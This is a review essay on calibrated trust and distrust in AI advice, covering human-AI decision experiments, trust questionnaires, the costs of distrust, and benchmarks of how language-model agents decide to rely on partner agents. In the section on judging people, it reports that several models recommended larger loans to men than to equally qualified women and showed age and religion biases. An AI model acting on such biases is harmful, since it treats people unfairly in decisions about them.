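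Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences and so gave them less reason to ask for changes. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the faulty paragraph, people who had answered questions left it unchanged 66% of the time and the others 57%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The more worrying result is where people missed the faults, because a user who has just discussed installing a lock may assume that the assistant has checked the delivery date too. The shorter reading time leaves out the time people spent answering the questions, so we can't tell whether they saved time overall.

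### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. It came from decision tasks, while tasks in which people created something, such as a text, showed gains.

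Adding the AI usually improved people's performance when they were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, adding people usually made the result worse. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice about it.

In their meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of showing explanations or confidence scores on how well people and AI performed together. This fits Bansal and colleagues' result, but an average over many kinds of explanation could hide a few that work. Probably very few of the experiments resembled the large mazes, where checking the explanation was far easier than doing the task. Many also used an AI much more accurate than the participants, which left people little room to improve on it. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against adding explanations by default than against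 ever using them.

### What a decisive trial would measure

A decisive trial would randomly assign people like Leila to use the same system with or without a remedy, on real past claims whose correct outcome is known. It should use the system's own mistakes, since planted ones may be easier to spot. The researchers would report how often each group followed right advice, how often it followed wrong advice, how many claims it decided correctly and how long it took. They would also need to estimate what people would have decided alone. Asking everyone for a first answer is itself a prompt to think, so a separate group could decide the same claims without advice.

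Two more groups would help to show why a remedy works. One would see explanations taken from other, similar claims. If these raised acceptance as much as the real explanations did, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content. The other group would see no explanation but would wait as long as it takes to read one, to test whether the extra time alone is enough to produce the effect.

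The trial would have to be large, because a good system is seldom wrong. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong advice, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, researchers would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If the system errs on one claim in ten, that means about 3,900 decisions per group. They would need still more because one person's decisions tend to be alike. The meal experiment showed each participant only six wrong suggestions.

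The trial should also last for months, because people may study explanations in their first week and ignore them by the tenth, or they may learn which ones to doubt, especially if they find out how their decisions turned out. Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that such feedback makes a large difference, so the trial should test each remedy with and without it.

Even this trial would cover only decisions with a known right answer, the limitation Benk and Sokol see in research on calibration generally.

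## When distrust of AI is warranted

Most attempts to stop people from following wrong AI advice also make them reject some right advice. Some researchers think people need distrust as well as trust to tell right advice from wrong, while others worry that distrust will keep people from benefiting from good systems. They disagree partly about whether distrust is just a low level of trust or a separate attitude, in which a person expects a system to fail or do harm.

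### One scale or two

Suppose Marta, a doctoral student, uses a chatbot to correct the grammar in her thesis and to suggest papers to cite. Its corrections have never made a sentence worse, but two of the papers it suggested did not exist. She accepts its corrections without checking them and searches the library catalogue for every reference.

Some models treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so more of one means less of the other. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) place Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model in this group, and Taddeo's equation, which represents distrust as negative e-trust, also belongs there. On a single scale, Marta's overall trust in the chatbot would be somewhere in the middle, but someone who has never used a chatbot might be there too.

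Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, proposed that trust and distrust are separate dimensions that can vary independently. Trust depends on whether a person expects the other party to do her good, and distrust on whether she expects harm. Someone with low trust merely lacks hope and confidence, while someone with high distrust is wary and watchful. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, apply the four combinations of high or low trust and distrust to a chatbot that is good at poems and bad at scientific references. The table adapts them to Marta's case.

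| | Low distrust | High distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | A newcomer with no opinion yet | A user who found invented papers and now avoids the chatbot or checks everything |
| High trust | A user who likes the grammar corrections and assumes the references are as good | Marta |

Marta's case doesn't refute the one-scale view. Trust is always trust to do something, so her trust in the chatbot could be high on the scale for grammar and low for references. The case for two dimensions is stronger if she expects both good and harm from the same task. She may expect the chatbot to find papers she would have missed, but also expect one in ten of its suggestions to be false. The first expectation affects whether she asks it for references, and the second whether she checks them. A defender of the single scale could reply that finding real papers and not inventing false ones are two tasks. Since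 anyone can divide a task in this way, examples alone won't settle the dispute.

### What questionnaires show

The questionnaire that researchers use most often to measure trust in AI comes from a study of automation by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). It has seven items about trust and five about distrust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because they found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between them. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust scores and combine all twelve items into one score.

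Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a good system and one of a bad system, and filled in the questionnaire after each. The good systems were a chatbot that answered simple questions correctly and a driverless car that drove safely. In the bad versions, the chatbot said that the sky was brown and the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. The researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed number of underlying attitudes, or factors, accounts for the correlations between people's answers. The table gives three standard measures of fit.

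| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or below | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or above | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Two factors fit much better than one but still miss the first threshold by a wide margin, so the study is better evidence against one factor than for exactly two. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, so they shared about half their variation. Spain and colleagues had earlier found two factors when they tested the questionnaire on automation.

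The second factor could come from the wording. All the trust items are positive and all the distrust items are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this has produced false factors in questionnaires about usability and website appearance, but they argue that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. Those reasons justify looking for two factors, but can't show that the factors in these data reflect attitudes rather than wording.

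They also asked about emotions. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, and negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If trust and distrust were exact opposites, the two correlations in each pair should be about the same size. However, some people rate almost any item highly, which would produce the same pattern by making all four correlations more positive.

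The videos were also a poor test of whether trust and distrust can coexist, since each showed a system that was either good or bad throughout. A better test would use something like Marta's chatbot, include positive and negative wording for both attitudes, and record how often people checked the output. If distrust scores predicted checking better than trust scores did, they would be worth collecting regardless of the factor analysis results. Peters and Visser's *The Importance of Distrust in AI* cites a hint of this from a study of expert-advice websites by McKnight and colleagues. In that study, people's general disposition to distrust was a better predictor of how much risk they perceived than their disposition to trust.

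In the meantime, Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. This seems sensible even if trust and distrust turn out to belong on one scale, because readers can combine two scores but can't recover them from an average.

### Errors and opposed interests

Peters and Visser argue that some distrust is healthy because even the best AI systems make errors. Lower trust alone would make people rely less on both right and wrong advice. To reject only the errors, people need to be wary and monitor the system, both of which Peters and Visser associate with distrust. Users should also have enough trust to use the system at all.

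Evidence for the benefits of distrust includes psychological experiments in which it made people more creative and improved their memory, and one in which people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. These experiments were not about advice from AI. Ruth Mayo, a psychologist who has reviewed such work, calls a distrustful mindset a "double-edged sword" because it also leads people to disbelieve correct information. So distrust might help people find a system's errors, or it might only lower their reliance on the system overall, as a general warning does. Mayo suggests that people should pause and consider whether a claim is accurate before they believe or reject it, but this helps only those who know enough to judge.

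Benjamin Paaßen and colleagues argue in *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* that people can have good reason to distrust a system even if it makes no errors. Their example is a health insurer that uses AI to estimate each customer's risk of illness, then raises the premium or refuses cover based on the estimate. Even though independent agencies have certified the system, a customer may distrust it because the insurer profits from scores that are too high, she can't see how the system works, or she thinks no machine should make such a decision. On this account, she distrusts how the insurer uses the system. She might welcome the same score if her doctor used it to offer her earlier screening.

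The insurer could harm the customer in two ways. First, it might inflate the scores. Paaßen and colleagues think that the incentive to do so can justify distrust even if the insurer doesn't overcharge anyone, but it seems more accurate to say that it justifies an investigation. If a thorough audit found no inflation, a customer who still expected it would be mistaken. Second, an accurate score might make her insurance unaffordable. She would then be right to expect harm, and a more accurate system wouldn't help her. She would have to challenge how the score is used.

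Paaßen and colleagues argue that all distrust depends on trusting something else, so we should separate healthy distrust of AI from prejudice against machines by looking at what the distrustful person trusts. A doctor who doubts an AI diagnosis trusts her own experience of the disease. A computer scientist with no medical knowledge may doubt the same diagnosis because he recognises a flaw in the image. Someone else may rely on news reports of racial bias in similar systems. This standard is useful, but they also count an intuition that "something is not right" as part of healthy distrust. Such a feeling can be a good reason to look more closely, but we can't tell from it alone whether a use of AI is harmful or just unfamiliar.

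### What distrust costs

People who distrust a good system either miss its benefits or use it and spend time checking it. Distrust also has a bad reputation in research on organisations. Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017) list transaction costs and revenge among the subjects that researchers have connected with it.

Paaßen and colleagues consider the objection that an institution could wait indefinitely for everyone to get over their distrust. Given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft, they think the delay is worthwhile for many current uses of AI, because people need time to learn about a proposal and decide whether they want it. This argument is persuasive for the insurer's risk score, but less so for a tool that finds brain bleeds, since patients could die during the delay.

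For checking, a rough calculation shows when distrust is worth the effort. A check pays if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, d is the chance that the check will catch the error, L is the loss this would prevent and c is the cost of the check. Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's references is false, Marta needs three minutes to look one up, and she always discovers the false ones. If a false reference would take her an hour to put right later, each check saves six minutes on average and costs three. She should therefore check them all. If a better chatbot invented only one reference in fifty, each check would save just over a minute and would no longer be worth it. But if a false reference could cost her ten hours of work, a check would save 12 minutes on average, and she should go on checking even the better chatbot.

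The insurer's customer may have far more at stake than Marta, but she has almost no chance of finding an error by herself, so d is close to zero. She may also be unable to act on her distrust. Paaßen and colleagues point out that people who apply for welfare or work under strict rules may have to accept the results of a system they distrust. They conclude that such cases often need regulation or other institutional action. An audit makes economic sense because many people share its cost. If it cost £200,000 and the insurer had 400,000 customers, each customer's share would be 50p.

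Distrust is therefore most useful when errors are common or serious and easy to catch, or when the people who run a system gain from harming those it affects. It is likely to do more harm than good when a system is seldom wrong, its mistakes do little damage, or people who refuse it have no equally good alternative.

### The warehouse and the public road

Lukyanenko and colleagues propose that very open, unpredictable systems deserve distrust. We can test this proposal by imagining one model of driverless cart that carries goods around a closed warehouse and also delivers them along a public road, at the same low speed in both places. On the road it may meet dogs, cyclists, children and snow. If openness justifies distrust, people should be warier of the cart on the road than in the warehouse.

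That is a reasonable starting point, but the cart's record could reverse it. If the cart has run for *n* hours without injuring anyone, we can be 95% confident that its injury rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. After 3,000 injury-free hours in the warehouse, it might still injure someone as often as once in 1,000 hours. After 300,000 injury-free hours on the road, the upper limit would be once in 100,000 hours. With these invented figures, we have more reason to be wary of the cart in the warehouse, where it might also meet people on foot at blind corners.

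However, the calculation assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. After 3,000 hours, the cart may have encountered nearly everything that happens in the warehouse, but 300,000 hours of summer driving show little about how a car handles ice. An open environment is therefore mainly a reason to be careful about how far a good record applies. Openness is a poor measure of danger, as the Toyota collision that Lukyanenko and colleagues mention also suggests. The vehicle hit the athlete inside the Tokyo Paralympic village, which was closed to the public.

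### Evidence for a given level of distrust

When distrust is about errors, researchers can compare how often people expect an AI system to fail with how often it fails in similar cases. Suppose Marta expects one in ten of a chatbot's references to be false. If an audit finds 20 false references among 200, her distrust is at the right level. If it finds two, she distrusts the chatbot too much.

When interests conflict, it also matters whom the errors favour. Suppose an auditor finds 100 wrong scores at the insurer, of which 70 are too high. If errors were equally likely to go either way, 60 or more would be too high only about 3% of the time, so 70 would be strong evidence that the system favours the insurer, even if it scored most customers accurately. An even split would remove this reason for distrust, although customers could still object to the use of accurate scores.

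An experiment could also test whether people distrust the system for these reasons. Researchers could adapt Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust by separately varying the risk score's accuracy and whether an insurer uses it to set premiums or a doctor uses it to offer screening. People whose distrust is warranted should distrust the score less when it is more accurate and when the doctor uses it. If only a more attractive website reduced their distrust, that distrust would be unwarranted.

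Finally, researchers could look at how distrustful people act. If distrustful users of a chatbot catch more of its errors without rejecting more of its correct answers, their distrust is helping them. For the insurer, researchers could compare how often customers appeal and how often they win. If distrustful customers appeal more often than others but win as large a share of their appeals, the extra appeals are probably as well founded as the rest. If they win a much smaller share, many of the extra appeals are a waste of time.

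## How AI agents decide to rely on one another

Marta decides for herself which of the chatbot's references to look up, but when one AI agent passes work to another, a program has to decide what to check. Researchers once studied this mainly in programs that followed fixed rules, such as the buyers and sellers in Taddeo's model of e-trust. Developers now build teams of language-model agents that divide up a task, exchange information and act on each other's output, sometimes with little human review. An agent will pass on its partners' errors if it accepts everything they produce, but it saves little work by delegating if it checks everything.

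### Three jobs and an unreliable partner

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested whether language models rely on a partner as much as the evidence justifies. They wrote 324 scenarios, each with three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or pay for a safer alternative. Each scenario states the cost of every action and the probabilities that govern the hypothetical partner's work, so Chu and Huang could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost over the rest of the scenario.

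In one scenario, an agent must get three jobs done, the first and last of type X and the middle one of type Y. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup, which always works but reveals nothing about the partner. For each type, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, which means it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it succeeds 30% of the time. After the first job, a software change may alter how good the partner is at X.

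If the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%. The software change then lowers it to 72.5%, so the partner has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last job. A failure there would cost 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the backup's price of 3.50. If the partner had failed the first job, its chance of succeeding at the last would be only 51%. Delegating would then have an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The result of the Y job should not affect the decision, because it isn't evidence about X.

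The table shows how seven models did. The last two columns cover scenarios where the best first move was not to buy a test, and scenarios where it was to accept a slightly higher immediate cost to learn about the partner.

| Model | Decisions correct | Scenarios with all three correct | Bought an unneeded test (of 32) | Paid a little more to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
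| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |

### The right direction and the wrong amount

To test whether reliance followed the partner's record, Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories. In most pairs, the partner had done well in one history and badly in the other. The best action differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Each model changed or kept its choice as it should have in 32 to 36 pairs, so the models clearly responded to the record. They were less good at choosing the best action. Sonnet changed or kept its choice correctly in all 36 pairs but chose the best action in both histories in only 31.

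In one pair of cases, the agent had a partner on a basic contract. The agent should have kept that contract if the partner's work passed a check, and moved to a more expensive contract that rewards performance if the work failed. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a pass and a guaranteed contract, which is even more protective, after a failure. They became more cautious when the partner failed, but paid for too much protection in both cases.

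Of the 108 unneeded tests that the models bought, 61 could not have lowered later costs. In another case, every model except Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and saved 0.046 on average.

Sonnet and Haiku also missed chances to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837, or use one adviser's route, at 1.860. Using one route shows whether that adviser was right, but reserving both shows only that at least one of them was. Over all three decisions, using one route costs less, at 8.68 compared with 9.28, yet Sonnet and Haiku reserved both. In seven similar scenarios that offered the same kind of information as a paid audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time, so it did not overlook information in general.

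The scores need careful interpretation. Chu and Huang ended a scenario whenever they could not read an action from a model's reply, and counted that reply as an error. At least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors must have been unreadable replies, given the number of decisions it never reached. Each model also went through each scenario only once. More importantly, before any work begins, the agent is told how likely its partner is to be good. The benchmark therefore measures how well models reason from known odds, but not whether they could estimate an unfamiliar agent's reliability.

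### Checking a teammate less

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, did not give models such odds. Four agents need a four-part password to escape, and each has solved one part. An agent can pay a coin to see the puzzle for a teammate's part and solve it too, or it can volunteer a password. A correct password frees all the survivors, and a wrong one kills the agent that gave it. If no agent volunteers in a round, a randomly chosen agent dies. Three of the agents were copies of the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was wrong.

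Some models check a lot regardless of what their partners do. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If the model with memory checked less, Chen took that as a sign of trust.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With a partner that was always right | After a partner's failure in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
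| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable partner, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%, while Gemini Flash hardly changed how much it checked. After an early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the partner that had failed, compared with 7% without memory. The two Claude models directed only about a quarter of their checks at that partner, which Chen interprets as renewed suspicion of the whole team. The results for Opus fit that interpretation, but Sonnet checked no more after the failure than it did with a faultless partner. Sonnet checked more when the partner failed twice after three good games.

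The timing of failures mattered too. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at a partner that failed in the first two games, but 24% at one that failed in games 1 and 5. Chen suggests that two failures in a row leave a model with a summary such as "this partner is unreliable", while scattered failures do not. Part of the gap may come from averaging, because the 24% includes three games in which the partner had failed only once.

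GPT-5.1 scored highest in every version of the game and Gemini Flash lowest. In the versions where the partner made mistakes, 99% of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody volunteered. But the rules penalize hesitation heavily, so the scores don't show that agents should check less in general. The puzzles were also simple arithmetic, and Chen ran the version with a reliable partner only five times per model.

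### Judging people and other models

Other experiments test what a model responds to when it has no record to rely on, or when the record conflicts with a label. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had models play a trust game. One player has $10 and sends some of it to another, who receives three times as much and may return a share. GPT-4 sent $6.90 on average when the other player could return money and $6.30 when it could not. People in an earlier study had sent $6.00 and $3.60, respectively. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates a return as people do. However, the possibility of a return added $2.40 to what people sent and only $0.60 to what GPT-4 sent, so most of what GPT-4 sent would count as generosity if a person had sent it. Most of the models they tested, all now old, sent more to humans than to other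 AI agents, and more to women than to men.

Models also respond to the three grounds of trust in Mayer and colleagues' 1995 definition. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models with 1,000 people in five situations, such as lending to a business owner or leaving children with a babysitter. Both generally treated someone better when the person's description suggested competence, benevolence and integrity, but the models followed the description more closely. The correlation between a babysitter's perceived competence and the hours of care was 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for people. People who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest, whereas the models kept these judgements more separate.

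The models therefore appear to follow the theory closely, and it may well have been in their training data. But they also responded to gender, age and religion, which are not part of the theory. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same qualities, and their biases about age and religion were stronger and more systematic than those of the human participants.

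*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared how models rate a source with how they use it. In mid-2024, eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms across 27 tasks. The models then saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, with one source right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and bet $100 on which would do better next. In these bets they favoured the algorithm, and the smaller models chose it about 68% of the time even when the human had the better record.

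When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, the models placed most of their bets on the better predictor, and their stated preference for humans had disappeared or slightly reversed. Findings about how models treat other agents can therefore go out of date in 18 months. The warning that ratings may not match bets will probably stay relevant for longer, since *Building and Measuring Trust* also found that models' stated trust in one another poorly predicted implicit measures of that trust.

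### Whether this behaviour is trust

Lerman and Dover call what they measured "emulated trust", Bo and colleagues describe preferences embedded in text, and Chen makes no claim about a model's internal beliefs. Under Lukyanenko and colleagues' definition, which allows machines to be trustors, an agent trusts a partner when it considers the partner's record and adjusts how much it checks. Under the 1995 definition, the trustor must be willing to be vulnerable, and it's unclear what a model could lose when it wastes a coin. Any loss usually falls on the people it works for.

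Someone building a team of agents doesn't need to decide whether a model's pattern of checking deserves the name of trust. Chen's results are useful to them if the pattern is stable enough to predict. But an agent may check less because it has learned that checking uses a lot of resources, rather than because its partner is reliable. Chen argues against this explanation because checking usually depended on the scripted partner's record. GPT-5.1's results support that argument better than Sonnet's, because GPT-5.1 focused sharply on the partner that failed, while Sonnet's figures were equal with and without an early failure.

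### Taddeo's assumptions

Taddeo's assumption that an artificial agent's decision criteria are known does not hold for language models. Nobody wrote a rule that GPT-5.1 should concentrate on the culprit, or that a man should get a larger loan. Researchers have to discover a model's criteria by experiment, much as they do with people.

A company can still measure an agent's record by logging every job it does. But the agent may not use the log as her model expects. Chen's agents carried a running summary from game to game, and they reacted to the order of the failures as well as the number. A simple success ratio would not reflect that order, or the software change in Chu and Huang's scheduling task.

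A single threshold doesn't work either, because the reliability an agent should require depends on the stakes. In the scheduling task, if the agent considers only the current job, delegating is worthwhile when the partner's chance of success is above 55% for the first job, 67.5% for the second and 70.8% for the last. Taddeo's minimum threshold can allow for this if the agent recalculates it for each job, since it depends on what the agent could achieve without the trustee. But the threshold leaves out the value of what the agent learns by delegating. Delegating the first job saves an average of 0.23 on the last one, because the agent can use the result to decide whether to buy the backup. An agent may therefore benefit from using a partner slightly below the threshold.

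The assumption of rational choice comes closest to being true, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol in scenarios that state all the odds and costs. The other six models often failed to choose the lowest-cost option even in those scenarios.

Taddeo's strict definition requires the trustor to select the trustee rationally for its trustworthiness. It can still apply to particular cases, but an observer can no longer assume that it does just because both parties are programs. Her wider definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require good reasons for trusting.

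Her idea of measuring e-trust by how much effort an agent spends on supervision also still works if researchers add a baseline like Chen's. Judged by the number of checks alone, GPT-5.4-mini with no memory of its partner (1.94 checks per game) would seem more trusting than Sonnet with a partner that had never been wrong (2.20).

### What a reputation score could add

Agents that often meet strangers could share their records, as the users of Web of Trust do in Taddeo's example. Chu and Huang indirectly tested how much this would help by telling the models, in 24 scenarios, the exact probability that each partner was in a good state. This is more than any reputation system could offer. In comparisons of decisions with the same history, Luna corrected four mistakes but made three new mistakes, and Haiku corrected six but made five new ones. Better information about partners is therefore not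 enough if an agent can't work out how to use it.

Shared ratings would also pass on the raters' faults. If an agent distrusted a whole team after one member failed, it might give poor ratings to members that had done nothing wrong. Ratings from many copies of the same model could all contain the same mistake, so a large number of them would be less reassuring than it seemed.

### A test of calibrated reliance between agents

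A good test would combine Chu and Huang's cost calculations with partners whose reliability the agent has to discover. The partners should be working agents that do tasks with known answers, such as finding a figure in a set of accounts, because their errors would then vary in how easy they are to spot. For each partner, researchers would need to record how often the agent accepted right work, how often it accepted wrong work and how much it spent on checking. They should also run the same model without memory, as Chen did, and compare the model with a simple rule such as "delegate if the success ratio is above the break-even level", because a model that does no better than the rule adds expense without improving the decision.

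The researchers should vary the partner's accuracy independently of its label, so that a reliable partner is sometimes described as a human expert and sometimes as an AI system. If how much an agent checks its partner's work depends on the label but not on the accuracy, its reliance is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. Some partners should also get better or worse partway through without announcement, since developers update real agents this way.

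Such a test has to be long. A partner that is right 85% of the time has about a 20% chance of getting its first ten jobs all right, so even a perfectly rational agent could easily mistake it for a better one. The chance of no mistakes in 20 jobs is about 4%. Each model should also repeat the whole sequence many times, because a single run can't show whether the model would make the same choices again.
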